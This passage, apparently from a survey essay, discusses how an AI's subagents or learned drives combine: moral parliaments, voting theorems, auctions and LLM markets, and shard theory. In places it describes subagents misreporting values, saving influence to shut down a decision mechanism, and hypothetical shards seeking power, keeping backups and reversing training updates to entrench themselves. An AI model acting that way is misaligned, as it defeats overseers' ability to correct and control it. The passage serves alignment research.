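Bostrom (2009), in *Moral uncertainty*, proposed settling moral doubts by imagining a parliament in which each theory gets delegates in proportion to its credence. The delegates bargain and then vote. They believe that an option with 30% of the votes has a 30% chance of winning, but the option with the most votes always wins. This false belief is meant to stop a majority from ignoring everyone else, without the drawbacks of a real lottery. Someone with 90% credence in egoism and 10% in total utilitarianism might then live selfishly but give some income to reducing existential risks, because the utilitarian delegates would concede other issues in exchange for that one.

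Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, illustrate the idea with Kira's dinner. Forty of her hundred delegates care only about human welfare and want pork pie. Thirty care about vertebrates and want linguine with clams. Ten care about all animals and want lentil curry, and the last twenty object only to pork. Few delegates rank the curry first, but none strongly objects to it. Newberry and Ord think it would probably win, because each group has a reason to make deals that rule out the dishes it finds worst.

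If a ballot is actually drawn at random and nobody bargains, each party's influence is limited to its share of the votes. S3 gets B a third of the time, whatever the value of K. Newberry and Ord argue that the lottery also discourages extreme options, since even a large majority has a reason to offer concessions to keep such options off the ballot.

However, those concessions can reward a party for starting from an extreme position. Suppose a further option is worth 0.9K to S3 and −10 to each of the others, and S3 announces that it will vote for it unless they support B. S1's expected utility is −2.8 if they refuse and 0.1 if they give in. S3 gets B for certain, and carrying out the threat would have lowered its expected utility by only about 0.03K. Nobody ends up voting for the extreme option, but the threat has removed the cap. This works only if S3 can make the threat credible, and a designer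 could forbid such deals.

The hidden majority rule can also remove the cap. Suppose ten versions of utilitarianism each have 9% of the delegates and prefer slightly different options, while egoism has 10%. Because the utilitarians believe a lottery will decide the outcome, they have little reason to agree on a single version. If they all vote for their favourites, egoism wins with 10% of the votes.

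### What no voting rule can offer

MacAskill and colleagues use an example to show an unavoidable limitation of voting rules. A manager is choosing between job candidates A, B and C and is unsure which of three moral views is right.

| Credence | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 30% | A, B, C |
| 30% | B, C, A |
| 40% | C, A, B |

Pairwise majority votes form a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The Borda count avoids the cycle by giving two points for a first place and one for a second. Per hundred voters, C gets 110 points, A gets 100 and B gets 90, so C wins. But if A withdraws, B beats C by 60 to 40, even though no voter has changed how they rank B and C.

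Arrow's theorem (1950), which Bhat and colleagues adapted to arbiters, shows that this problem is general. If a rule turns every set of rankings of three or more options into one consistent ranking, respects unanimous preferences, and compares any two options without regard to the others, then one fixed voter dictates the result. That voter need not have extreme values, so the theorem doesn't predict that S3 will take over.

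Variance voting satisfies the unanimity condition but not independence from third options, which is why the doomsday option can affect the result. Ecoffet and Lehman suspect that Nash voting satisfies independence but not unanimity. Using normalised scores instead of rankings doesn't avoid the dilemma. According to *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, a forum post on such methods, every normalisation that respects unanimity and has no dictator is sensitive to irrelevant options and open to manipulation by lying.

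Unanimity may be a weaker requirement than it looks. Szabo and Modgil (2026), in *Accounting for Context*, let the credence in a theory vary with the action it is judging. A small robot might trust a utilitarian theory's estimate of the value of saving the person in front of it, but not the theory's forecast of how long a blockade will keep medicine scarce. They prove that many aggregation rules can then rank one action above another that every theory prefers. For example, suppose one theory scores two actions at 10 and 9, and another scores them at 2 and 1, so both prefer the first action. If the theories have credences of 0.09 and 0.91 for the first action, it averages about 2.7. If they have equal credences for the second, it averages 5 and wins. Szabo and Modgil compare this to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds in every group reverses when the groups are combined.

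The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, from the 1970s, shows that if at least three options can win, any voting rule that uses no chance and has no dictator will sometimes reward a voter for misreporting its preferences. In the hiring example, the view that ranks A first can claim to prefer B. B then beats C by 120 points to 110, and the view gets its second choice instead of its last. Under range normalisation, as under Nash bargaining, S3 can gain by falsely claiming that A is worth nothing to it. If S1 and S3 share a system without S2, A beats B by 1.5 to 1.125 with honest reports, but S3's lie reduces A's total to 1, so B wins.

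MacAskill and colleagues think tactical voting isn't a problem for moral uncertainty, because theories aren't agents and can't conceal anything. That reasoning doesn't apply to every learned subagent, since tactical voting emerged among subagents trained under Nash voting. Variance voting takes each subagent's preferences directly from its Q-values, which works as long as the designer can read those values and the subagent can't alter them to sway the vote.

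Drawing a random ballot avoids the theorem by using chance. Without bargaining, no voter can gain by naming anything but its favourite. But if each voter has a different favourite worth 100 out of 100, the draw can never pick an option that everyone values at 99. It also gives every extremist a chance of winning. Ecoffet and Lehman imagine a theory with 0.1% credence that wants to shut down the internet forever. If the agent draws a new ballot for every decision, this theory has a 63% chance of winning at least once in a thousand decisions. A designer could instead make one draw before deployment, but many teams may deploy many agents, each with its own draw, so the theory could still win in one of them.

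## Subagents that must pay for control in auctions and markets

Under Nash voting, every subagent starts each episode with the same budget, regardless of how its earlier votes turned out. In a market, subagents pay for control out of wealth that they earn through good decisions, so one that exaggerates can go broke. The forerunner of such systems is Eric Baum's Hayek machine of the 1990s, in which simple rules bid for the right to act. Baum's program removed rules that went broke and introduced new ones. *Decentralized Reinforcement Learning* (Chang, Kaushik and colleagues, 2020) credits Baum with observing that a rule's best bid is its Q-value.

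### Paying for a broken promise

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, use an auction to build what they call a boundedly rational inductive agent, one that learns from experience with limited computing power. Its subagents are programs that give advice on each decision. Every round works as follows:

1. Each subagent recommends an option and promises a reward between 0 and 1.
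2. It bids the amount it promised, or all its wealth if it has less than that.
3. The system takes the option that the highest bidder recommends.
4. The highest bidder pays its bid and receives the reward that the option earns.
5. Every subagent gets a small allowance, which shrinks over time.

A subagent that delivers exactly what it promised breaks even, and one that promises too much loses the difference.

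Suppose option A earns the system 0.6 and option B earns 0.1. S1 recommends A and promises 0.6. S3 recommends B and promises 1. Each starts with a wealth of 2. If we leave out the allowance, the first three rounds go as follows.

| Round | S1's bid | S3's bid | Option taken | S3's wealth afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 1 | B | 1.1 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 1 | B | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.2 | A | 0.2 |

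S3 controls the first two rounds and then can't afford to outbid S1. A K of 100 would not help it, because no promise can exceed 1.

The allowance lets S3 try again. In one of Oesterheld and colleagues' examples, the first subagent on the list gets 1/n in round n, or about 14.4 in total over the first million rounds. S3 must bid at least 0.6 to win and gets back only 0.1, so it loses at least 0.5 with each win. Even with this allowance and its starting wealth of 2, it can win at most 32 of those rounds.

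S3 always gets another chance, because the theory requires the agent to keep testing any subagent that keeps promising more than the agent itself expects. The agent may keep rejecting that subagent only if the subagent's total shortfall in these tests grows without limit. The agent's own estimates also must not exceed its rewards on average in the long run. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that such an agent eventually does at least as well as the guaranteed reward of a safe option. If an efficient program can identify an option that always yields at least 0.6, the agent's average reward will eventually be at least 0.6.

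The guarantee concerns long-run averages, so it offers little protection against a single disaster. Testing S3 now and then does little harm if B only wastes a minute of computing time, but even one test would be too dangerous if B could destroy the system.

### Second-price auctions

In the auction above, winners pay their own bids, so a subagent can profit by bidding a little less than it expects to earn. A second-price auction removes this incentive because the highest bidder still wins but pays the second-highest bid.

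Suppose control is worth 0.8 to S1. If the best rival bid is 0.6, S1 pays 0.6 and gains 0.2 whether it bids 0.8 or 80. If the best rival bid is 0.9, an honest bid of 0.8 loses and S1 pays nothing, while a bid of 80 wins and S1 pays 0.9 for something worth 0.8. Bidding below 0.8 never lowers the price S1 pays when it wins, and may make it lose when winning would have been profitable. An honest bid is therefore at least as good as any other, whatever the others do.

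Chang and colleagues applied this to tasks with many steps. Each subagent can make one kind of change to the state of the task, and the winner of each auction makes its change and then sells the result to the next winner. Its profit is

reward + γ × (highest bid in the next auction) − (second-highest bid in this auction)

where γ is the discount factor. Chang and colleagues prove that if every subagent bids its true Q-value, none can gain by bidding differently, and the system follows the best policy for the total reward.

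But there are other equilibria, including one that favours an extreme bidder. Suppose control is worth 1 to one subagent, which bids 100, and 2 to another, which bids 0. The first wins and pays nothing. To take control, the second would have to bid more than 100 and pay 100 for something worth 2. Neither can gain by changing its bid, so this is an equilibrium.

High bids can also create money, because the previous winner receives the highest bid while the new winner pays only the second-highest. A subagent can therefore bid 1,000 without paying more, which makes the previous step look far more valuable than it is. Chang and colleagues call this a market bubble.

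Their remedy is to give every subagent at least one identical copy. When both copies bid honestly, the two highest bids are equal, so the winner pays what it bid. The copies also compete with each other during training, which discourages wild bids. But copying doesn't remove the bad equilibrium. If one subagent bids 100 and all the others bid 0, none of them can gain by changing its bid, however many copies there are.

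The experiments were small. In the first, four options gave rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and subagents with copies learned to bid closer to these values than subagents without copies or in a first-price auction. In the second, the system had to move right along a chain of six states to receive a reward of 0.8. All three versions without copies failed to learn the best policy. In two of them, bids fell almost to zero, so the final reward never reached the subagents that acted earlier. In the other, a bubble made the subagent for moving left outbid the one for moving right. The version that learned fastest had copies and paid each seller only what the buyer paid.

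A society of subagents also adapted faster than a single learner when Chang and colleagues switched the rewards of two goals in a pair of rooms. In all these tests, the subagents' earnings came from one shared reward, and no subagent had values of its own to exaggerate apart from its interest in profit.

### Markets of language models

Gemp, Trivedi and colleagues (2026) object in *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions* that copies are unrealistic when different people own the subagents. A copy drives the original's profit to zero, so no owner would make one or have a reason to take part.

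Having no competition is worse. Gemp and colleagues simulated a chain of translators in which translating French to English cost $0.50 directly and $0.02 through Spanish. With one translator on each link, those with no rival bidders cut their bids to almost nothing. The translators before them then earned too little to cover their costs and went broke, which removed competition at still earlier steps until the whole market failed. With several translators per link, each with slightly different costs, the market settled on the cheaper route through Spanish.

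Gemp and colleagues preferred first-price auctions, in which subagents learn to misreport what control is worth to them. Each subagent learns both that value and what fraction of it to bid, and the method used to learn the fraction makes a large difference. A market of small language models answered 73.4% of a set of research questions correctly under one method and 40.0% under another, in which the models learned to bid too low as competition grew. The same small model working alone scored 48.4%, and a much more expensive model scored 78.8%. Malicious bids and collusion remain untested.

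The objection to copies matters less inside one AI system, because a developer who owns all the subagents can copy them freely and they can't refuse to take part.

In *Economy of Minds*, Qi, Su and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the Hayek machine with language models. All the subagents use the same model with different instructions, and each has a fixed bid. A newcomer's bid is slightly higher than its rivals' bids in its first auction, so it wins that auction whether or not its action is worth the price. If the action doesn't lead to a reward or a high bid from the next subagent, the newcomer loses wealth, and the program removes it when its wealth falls below zero.

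On competition mathematics, subagents limited to short answers improved from 15.9% to 57.0% in the best run, but their average was 43.9%, below the 51.9% of a single unrestricted model. On financial research, the full system averaged 52.5%. It averaged 48.0% without auctions and 26.0% when it didn't replace bankrupt subagents with new ones that tried to correct their mistakes. Replacing bankrupt subagents seems to have mattered more than choosing the highest bidder. Payments stop after training, so a subagent that still bids too much at that point keeps its bid and loses no money.

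A designer can correct overbidders' claims in advance instead of waiting for them to run out of money. In *Agora* (2026), language models bid for tasks using a calibrated estimate of their chance of success, which the system raises to a power of at most 1. A power of 0.5, for example, shrinks the gap between 0.95 and 0.99 from 0.04 to 0.02, so a model gains less by slightly exaggerating a high estimate.

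Similar problems arise when a model is trained on people's judgments. Training can in effect combine those judgments using a Borda count, and *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that annotators can then gain by misreporting their preferences. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) studies rules under which nobody can gain by lying, such as voting issue by issue or letting one randomly chosen participant decide. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) also considers a weaker standard, which allows only a small gain from lying.

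### Betting influence on predictions

Subagents can also bet their influence on what they expect to happen. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) considers a machine that serves two owners with different beliefs. In its example, Alice and Bob have a robot that will divide a cake. Each gets a utility of 30 from a whole cake and 20 from half. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will look red to the robot's camera, and Bob is 90% sure that it will look green.

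If the robot cuts the cake in half, each gets 20. If it gives Alice the whole cake when it looks red and Bob the whole cake when it looks green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both prefer the bet, but a robot that maximises a fixed weighted sum of their utilities can't offer it to them. Critch proves that a policy on the Pareto frontier must instead give owner j a weight proportional to

wⱼ × Pⱼ(what the machine has observed)

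where wⱼ is the starting weight and Pⱼ is the probability that owner j gave to those observations, given the machine's actions. With equal starting weights, a red cake gives Alice nine times Bob's weight. Giving her the whole cake then scores 0.9 × 30 = 27, against 20 for cutting it in half. If the owners share the same beliefs, the weights never change, and the rule reduces to Harsanyi's weighted sum.

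*Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (Desai, Critch and Russell, 2018) tested this on a simulated frozen lake with two goals. One owner wanted the agent to reach goal 1 and was certain that its moves always worked. The other wanted goal 2 and believed that each move had a 20% chance of slipping. On a lake without slips, the agent first headed for goal 2, then turned towards goal 1 after eight successful moves. On the slippery lake, its first move slipped. The first owner's weight immediately dropped to zero, and the agent went to goal 2.

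Desai and colleagues also estimated how much reward the losing owner would expect at each step. On the lake without slips, the second owner's expected reward stayed high until the agent turned, then fell sharply. An owner in that position may want to end the arrangement.

These bets don't correct for scale. If Bob multiplies his utilities by 100, giving him the whole cake scores 0.1 × 3,000 = 300 even when the cake looks red, far above the 27 for giving it to Alice. Critch acknowledges that owners might exaggerate how much the machine's decisions affect them, or how well they would do without a deal, and leaves the problem open.

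### Staking everything

The owner who was certain that moves never slip had staked everything on that belief. That owner can gain weight even if the belief is false. On a lake where each move has a 20% chance of slipping, there is a 17% chance that eight moves in a row succeed. If they do, that owner's weight will have grown about sixfold relative to the other's.

Repeated bets at fair odds show the pattern more clearly. Suppose a hundred subagents, including S3, each have 1% of the influence over a system, and S3 bets all of its influence on heads at even odds each time a fair coin is tossed. After six tosses, S3 has 64% of the influence in one of the 64 equally likely outcomes and none in the other 63. Its average share across all the outcomes is still 1%.

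Being better informed doesn't make this strategy safe. Suppose another subagent starts with a thousandth of the influence and is right 60% of the time at even odds. If it stakes everything each time, it needs nine wins in a row to gain a majority. It has about a 1 in 99 chance of doing this, and otherwise it loses everything. If it instead stakes a fifth of its influence each time and wins 60 bets out of 100, its share grows from 0.1% to about 0.75%.

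If a subagent's utility rises in proportion to its influence, staking everything maximizes its expected utility, provided the others can cover its bets. A subagent with diminishing returns from influence would hold some back. In a market, the boldest subagents therefore lose everything in most futures but gain control in a few.

Having many bold subagents makes it more likely that one of them will take control. Suppose 64 subagents with equal influence each stake everything on a different sequence of six coin tosses. Each toss eliminates half of the remaining subagents, so one is certain to hold all the influence after the sixth, even though each started with only a 1-in-64 chance.

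### Ngo's coalitional agency

Ngo's proposal for replacing weighted sums, which he calls coalitional agency, brings several of these procedures together. He thinks of an agent as a coalition of subagents, each a fairly consistent cluster of beliefs and goals. They can't foresee every decision they will face, so they would bargain over ways of making decisions instead of over outcomes. He suggests a different procedure for each kind of disagreement:

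- Prediction markets would settle beliefs. A subagent buys shares in claims that it considers underpriced and sells shares in those it considers overpriced. It can specialise in one subject, and it can profit by correcting prices that contradict each other.
- Auctions would settle actions. A trader can profit by predicting a single part of a plan, but carrying out the plan requires control over every part. An auction like Oesterheld and colleagues' gives one plan that control and makes its backer pay for overestimating the reward.
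- Votes would settle values. No later event reveals whose values were right, so a prediction market would have nothing to pay out on. Ngo favours random ballots.

Ngo sees Critch's result as a sign that subagents bargaining over procedures would end up with something like a prediction market. He calls the proposal vague and tentative, and hopes to develop a rigorous version.

One critic argues that the structure is unnecessary, because an ordinary agent could choose to act as such a coalition would want. Another argues that it is unstable, because the subagents could pick a leader at random and let it maximise its own utility from then on. Ngo replies that this would be far from the Pareto frontier, so the subagents could all do better by other means. His reply is convincing for subagents with diminishing returns, but those with linear utilities, like Alice and Bob in his cake example, might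 lose nothing by choosing a leader at random.

### Why no outcome can expose a large K

Auctions can expose a false promise only if there is a result to compare it with. When S3 promised a reward of 1 and B earned 0.1, everyone could see the shortfall, but no event could disprove a claim by S3 that B is worth 100 to it.

Suppose the designer rewards each winner in its own utility instead of through a shared reward, and the subagents bid in a second-price auction to choose between A and B. Each bids what it would lose if the other won, which is 0.7 for S1 and 0.5K for S3, so S3 wins once K exceeds 1.4, as under W-learning. At K = 100, S3 pays 0.7 and gains 50. Because its gain covers its payment, it never goes broke, and the auction rewards inflated values instead of punishing them.

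A fixed budget of tokens prevents this, as it does under Nash voting, because a large K doesn't give a subagent more tokens. If S3 spends all its tokens on the first of a hundred decisions, it has none left for the other ninety-nine.

The budget limits S3's total influence but not its influence over any one decision, and a single decision may be enough for it to take control. S3 could keep its wealth by making accurate promises for thousands of rounds, then overbid for an action that shuts down the auction, since it would no longer need the wealth it spent.

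Wealth can also concentrate in subagents that have earned it. In a chip-design task, Qi and colleagues found that wealth accumulated in the subagents that repeatedly helped set new records, and the descendants of one planner came to dominate an auction. When they added a subagent with access to every tool to the financial research task, it multiplied briefly and then shrank back to a single copy, while some specialists grew to between five and eight copies. This result is encouraging, but it comes from one test in which the subagents competed to be useful, not to impose different values.

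Skill at prediction is a poor reason to give a subagent more say over values. A subagent that forecasts traffic well might also want the car to ignore speed limits. Under Critch's rule, its accurate forecasts would give that wish more weight. Ngo's separate votes could prevent this, but only if subagents can't use their market winnings to buy votes.

A designer could also limit concentration by giving every subagent a steady income, but this weakens the penalty for exaggeration. If S3 received 0.05 in every round of the first example, it could afford to impose B about once every ten rounds forever. Oesterheld and colleagues' shrinking allowance avoids this but makes it harder for a subagent to recover after running out of money. With an allowance of 1/n in round n, a subagent that goes broke in round one million needs about 650,000 more rounds to save 0.5, even if its advice is now the best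 available.

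## Learned drives inside one network: the diamond-seeking agent

In an auction or a vote, a designer chooses how the subagents' preferences combine, but when a single network learns several drives during training, the aggregation rule is whatever the trained weights implement. No drive comes with a utility function that an engineer could read off and rescale. Alex Turner and Quintin Pope proposed shard theory in 2022 to explain how such drives form and which of them end up steering the network.

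### How reward builds a shard

A shard is a learned influence on decisions, triggered by certain contexts. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, gives the example of a person who sees a friend smile. The person's reward centre activates, and the brain strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to meet the friend or telling a joke. Similar situations then bring up similar thoughts, and the person has a friendship shard. *Shard Theory*, a reference page on the Alignment Forum, applies the same account to artificial networks, in which a circuit that earns reward becomes more likely to trigger again on similar inputs.

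Turner and Pope describe how reflexes could grow into plans. A baby first learns to grab juice in front of it. One day it turns around by chance, sees juice and drinks it. The reward strengthens the turn as well as the grab, so the baby becomes more likely to turn around when it has reason to think juice is behind it. Over time many such shards form, and the active ones push for or against the plans the baby is considering. Shard theorists call this bidding, but shards pay nothing, unlike bidders in an auction. Each shard pushes in whatever way led to its favoured plans in the past.

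On this account, a network doesn't generally pursue reward itself, just as the person in the example cares about friends and not about the activity of a reward centre. Shards also aren't complete agents. Turner guesses that even advanced shards would share the network's model of the world rather than each have their own. A reflex to approach nearby diamonds is barely a subagent, but a drive that shapes long-term plans for acquiring diamonds is much closer to one.

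### What takes the place of K

A shard's influence on a decision depends on whether the situation triggers it and how strongly training has connected it to the network's output. Shards don't report utilities, so a shard can't inflate them to gain influence.

A simplified model shows how that strength could grow. Suppose a network can either approach an object or ignore it, and a shard adds z to the score for approaching. The softmax function then gives approaching a probability of p = 1/(1 + e^−z). If approaching earns a reward of r and ignoring earns nothing, the simplest form of policy-gradient training raises z on each trial by an average of

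ηrp(1 − p)

where η is the learning rate. The increase shrinks as p nears 1, because the network has little left to learn. Starting from z = 0 with η = 0.01, a reward of 1 raises z to about 4.5 after 10,000 trials. A reward of 100 raises it to about 9.2, only twice as much.

A larger reward still matters, though. If two shards with strengths of 4.5 and 9.2 later push for opposite actions, softmax makes the stronger shard's action about 110 times as likely. But a shard that earns a reward of 1 on a million occasions also reaches 9.2, so frequent reinforcement can strengthen a shard as much as large rewards do. If the shards earn their rewards on different prompts, a method like GRPO removes the effect of reward size but not of frequency.

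A shard's strength also matters only when something triggers the shard. Suppose one shard adds 2 to its favoured option in 90% of decisions, and another adds 10 in 1% of them. The second nearly always wins when the two conflict, but the first affects far more of the agent's decisions. The second could control the agent as a whole only if one of the rare decisions it influenced changed how the agent made all the others.

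### Turner's training plan

Turner illustrates the theory with a plan for training an AI that makes many diamonds. Diamonds stand in for human values because they are much easier to define. The AI in the story kills everyone, which Turner accepts because the exercise is only about whether simple training could give an AI a chosen goal and keep it there. The plan runs roughly as follows:

1. A network learns about the world from a large body of data, including what diamonds are, and then learns to control a robot by imitating people.
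2. Trainers reward it for approaching diamonds and penalise it for approaching sapphires, chairs or shiny white objects that aren't diamonds.
3. They set it harder tasks, such as mazes and simulated chess, with a diamond at the end of each.
4. They offer it gambles. Taking two diamonds for certain earns a negative reward, and taking a 50% chance of five earns a positive one.
5. The agent comes to understand its own training, and it avoids changes that would lead it to make fewer diamonds.

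Turner also expects a strong shard for seeking power, because power helps with almost any task, and weaker ones for reward, games and human approval. Shards sometimes work against each other. For example, a shard for looking at diamonds might lead the agent to admire some nearby stones and miss a brief chance to acquire a hundred others. If the agent acquired the hundred first and looked at the nearby ones afterwards, both the looking shard and the acquiring shard would do better. Turner expects a reflective agent to notice such waste and combine its shards into one consistent utility function, a step he calls a values handshake.

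### Soares's objections

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute raised four objections. The first was that the training would produce an unintelligent robot that steers towards diamonds. He added that tasks requiring real thought would also reward understanding the world or using memory efficiently, and those could become goals in their own right. Turner replied that chess and difficult mazes already require thought, and that reinforcement learning could make the agent better than its human demonstrators by finding better ways to combine the skills it had copied from them. He had no objection to extra goals as long as the diamond shard was strong.

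Soares also expected the agent to learn near misses, such as a liking for glittering things, for stones cut in a certain style, or for being close to diamonds. Turner asked why these would replace the diamond shard instead of forming alongside it. He regards this as one of the main ways the plan could fail, but thinks fairly simple changes to training could prevent it. A commenter on the original plan pointed out that no stage rewards the agent for creating new diamonds. The agent might even come to dislike distant diamonds. Turner agreed that trainers could add such a reward, though he expected an agent with a drive to acquire diamonds to make them anyway.

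The third objection, about reflection, matters most here. Many human values apply only in some situations. Soares noted that most people couldn't bring themselves to kill a hundred thousand people one by one, yet people can drop a nuclear bomb. Someone who noticed this inconsistency might decide to care more about distant people, or less about those nearby. The stronger feeling doesn't always prevail, either. A person may greatly enjoy mocking a rival group and feel only slightly uneasy about it, but on reflection the unease may prevail. Soares saw no reason to think that an agent with many shards would settle on diamonds in particular.

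Turner answers that a strong diamond shard would push against any compromise that yielded no diamonds. An agent that decides mainly by how many diamonds will result would foresee the outcome and reject the proposal. In the rival-group example, he thinks the enjoyment loses because it conflicts directly with other strong values, such as kindness. A drive to make staples competes with a drive to make diamonds only for materials and energy, which the two can divide.

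Soares's last objection was that Turner had solved a different problem. Researchers originally asked for an AI that would definitely maximise diamonds, because learning how to build one would teach them how to direct an AI at any target. Turner said that he had never claimed to solve that problem and thought choosing it was a mistake. He thinks it is extremely hard to produce an agent that cares about only one quantity, and he wanted an agent that made many diamonds while also valuing other things.

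### How far the diamond shard's opposition goes

Turner's reply to the third objection is persuasive, but it assumes that the diamond shard is already strong when the shards bargain. It would be much more persuasive if each shard had a veto, as John and David did over their pizza toppings. Every shard would then have to gain from the final bargain, but the shards would also need to be quite intelligent. The commenter who noticed the missing reward considered this possibility but had little confidence in it, and Turner doesn't expect shards to have vetoes either.

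Without a veto, the diamond shard is one influence among several. Suppose it subtracts 5 from the score of a plan that yields no diamonds, while a power-seeking shard and a curiosity shard each add 4. The total is 3, so the agent favours the plan. The argument therefore suggests that a dominant shard has a good chance of remaining dominant, but not that a weak shard would keep its influence.

The same commenter doubted that the intended shard would dominate, because people make systematic mistakes when they give rewards. In one well-known experiment, a simulated robot hand learned to hover in front of a ball so that it appeared to human judges to be grasping the ball. The commenter expected a shard's weight to grow exponentially with the number of rewards it correctly anticipates. If each correctly anticipated reward doubled a shard's weight, a shard that also anticipated ten of the judges'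 mistakes would end up with 1,024 times the weight of one that didn't.

Pope replied that training tends to produce a large collection of shards with slightly different concepts of a diamond, so the intended one would survive. The commenter answered that even if it did, a group of similar shards with most of the weight would control the agent's behaviour. Turner rejected the comparison with prediction, but conceded that if weights did grow exponentially, far fewer shards, perhaps only one, would control most situations. Whether many shards share control of a learned network or a few dominate may therefore depend on how quickly small advantages compound during training. The simplified model above gives slower growth, because a shard's strength levels off once it reliably determines what the agent does.

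### What could still favour an extreme shard

Even without a K to report, a shard with extreme aims may have advantages, one of which is that its aims can't be satisfied. In Turner's story, the versions of the diamond drive that pursue diamonds more aggressively find more of them and so earn more reward. By the end, these versions largely run the agent. The gambles in stage 4 add to the effect by teaching the agent to value a fifth diamond as much as the first, a linear preference that can never be satisfied. But this happens because the trainers reward extra diamonds. If they rewarded the agent for stopping at ten, the same process would favour a drive that can be satisfied.

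A drive's generality may matter more than how extreme it is. Every task ends at a diamond, so every success strengthens the diamond shard, while only success in mazes strengthens a maze-solving shard. Training also keeps strengthening the power-seeking shard, which doesn't have extreme values, because power helps with nearly everything, including collecting diamonds. Turner's agent therefore has an alignment problem of its own, since the diamond shard could lose influence to a drive that grew because it was useful.

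A shard that can plan has a further advantage over one that only reacts. *What should we think about shard theory in light of chain-of-thought agents?*, a forum discussion, repeats the researcher LawrenceC's list of the theory's nine main claims, which includes "agentic shards will seize power". LawrenceC gives the example of a drive to be healthy that steers a person away from a sweet shop. The craving for sweets is then never triggered, so it isn't strengthened.

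LawrenceC also gives a small model in which softmax converts each shard's strength into the probability that the agent follows it. If a planning shard and a reflex both have a strength of 1, the agent follows each half the time. If the planning shard grows to 5 while the reflex stays at 1, the agent follows the reflex 1.8% of the time, and if the planning shard grows to 10, about 0.01% of the time. To achieve this, the planning shard only has to keep the agent out of situations that would strengthen the reflex, and its values don't need to be more extreme.

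One reader of Soares's objections took this further and argued that the final utility function would mostly reflect the one or few shards closest to the agent's reasoning about itself. The reader contrasted an urge to eat ice cream on sight with a belief that eating ice cream is morally valuable. A reflective mind can treat the urge as an arbitrary fact about itself and plan around it. On this view, a shard could be overwhelming whenever something triggered it and still have almost no influence on the final utility function.

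A shard would gain the greatest advantage by influencing later training. Turner's agent can keep backups of itself, reverse updates that weaken its interest in diamonds, and limit how strongly other shards activate. He also mentions a possible "internal coup", in which some shards suddenly push for changes to the agent that would shift the balance in their favour. A shard could then turn a brief lead into permanent control, much as S3 could in an auction by saving its money for one decisive bid.

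### After the shards settle

The researcher Wei Dai asked Turner whether an agent made of shards would eventually become an ordinary utility maximiser. Turner agreed that many would. His example is an agent that cares about both dogs and diamonds but daydreams about dogs while it works, and so gets less of both. Its shards would have reason to adopt a consistent way of deciding. He adds that the shards would choose the utility function for their own purposes, and would reject one if they could foresee that it would fill the universe with tiny objects that only technically counted as dogs or diamonds.

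If the result is a weighted sum, the problem with Alice and Bob's cakes arises again, because a slightly higher weight could give one shard everything. Turner expects gains from trade to reduce this problem, since some comets might be better suited to making diamonds and others to making staples. Suppose one comet can become either 10 diamonds or 2 staples, and another either 2 diamonds or 10 staples. With equal weights, the first becomes diamonds and the second becomes staples. The diamond shard gets both only if its weight is more than five times that of the staple shard. Differences between resources therefore protect the weaker shard only when its disadvantage is small.

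Dai also worried that the shards might not be clever enough to pick a good utility function, or might pick one that suited them and not humanity. Competition with other AIs might also force them to settle on one before they were ready.

### Whether a small share is enough

Dai also worried about a milder outcome than one shard getting everything. In this outcome, only one or a few of an AI's many values concern people, and human values end up with a small share of the universe. Most of the possible value would then be lost, even though human values weren't completely overruled. A shard that did concern people might also be based on a distorted version of what is good for them, and a future built on it could be terrible.

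Turner replied that getting part of an AI's motivation exactly right seems much easier than getting all of it right. He argued that the more interests are involved in the bargaining, the better the chance that some of them favour people. He also distinguished two meanings of "exactly right". One is that a value might have to withstand every plan that could exploit a flaw in it. He thinks realistic agents don't need this, because their values guide the search for plans and can steer it away from those plans. The other is that good treatment of people might depend on many details of how a value affects decisions. He finds this plausible and thinks those details could be very hard to get right.

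A small share of the resources could be enough if people's needs are limited, just as a satiable party to a Nash bargain can be fully satisfied with 1%. But a shard has to get that share first, and in Turner's story the diamond-seeking agent kills everyone despite having a weak shard for human approval. That shard triggers mainly around people in settings like those of the agent's early training, and it has little influence on the plans that matter. Guaranteeing a minimum share would require something like the Nash rule, and no one has shown that training would produce such a rule.

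### How a reflex becomes a bargainer

Much of this depends on a transition that shard theory describes only in outline. At the start of training, a shard is little more than a rule to approach a nearby diamond. By the end, shards predict the consequences of plans and negotiate a joint utility function. One critic wrote that the theory has a "big hole in the middle". Researchers already expected an AI to start as a collection of simple rules and end as a rational agent, but they didn't know what happened in between. According to the critic, shard theory moves this gap inside the agent, because it doesn't explain how each shard makes the same change.

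Turner agreed that there was a substantial gap and said he had been trying to write rough code for how planning by shards might work. Another critic complained that the theory mostly restates the common assumption that neural networks are sets of simple rules, and thought it would be more useful to study how such rules combine into subagents that become more goal-directed at each level. LawrenceC noted that the theory has no precise definition of a shard and no procedure for finding the shards in a given network. It also doesn't specify how much weight each shard has or how the planner combines their influences, and one would need both to calculate whether an extreme shard wins.

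Recent language models that write out their reasoning have revived the question. In *What should we think about shard theory in light of chain-of-thought agents?*, one participant argues that the theory describes current language models fairly well, because they don't maximise any single quantity and don't treat reward as their goal. But the participant expects both to change as models become more intelligent and reflective, which would make the theory a poor guide to the systems that matter most. Another participant had long criticised the theory, arguing that a more agentic shard would eventually take control, but was unsure whether this was an objection to the theory or one of its predictions.

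### A maze-solving network with several goals

The best-known experimental test, *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, including Turner, 2023), studied a much simpler network, with 3.5 million parameters, that other researchers had trained to find cheese in a maze. During training, the cheese was always in the five-by-five area at the top right. Because going to the cheese and going to that corner earned almost the same rewards, the size of the rewards couldn't determine which goal the network learned.

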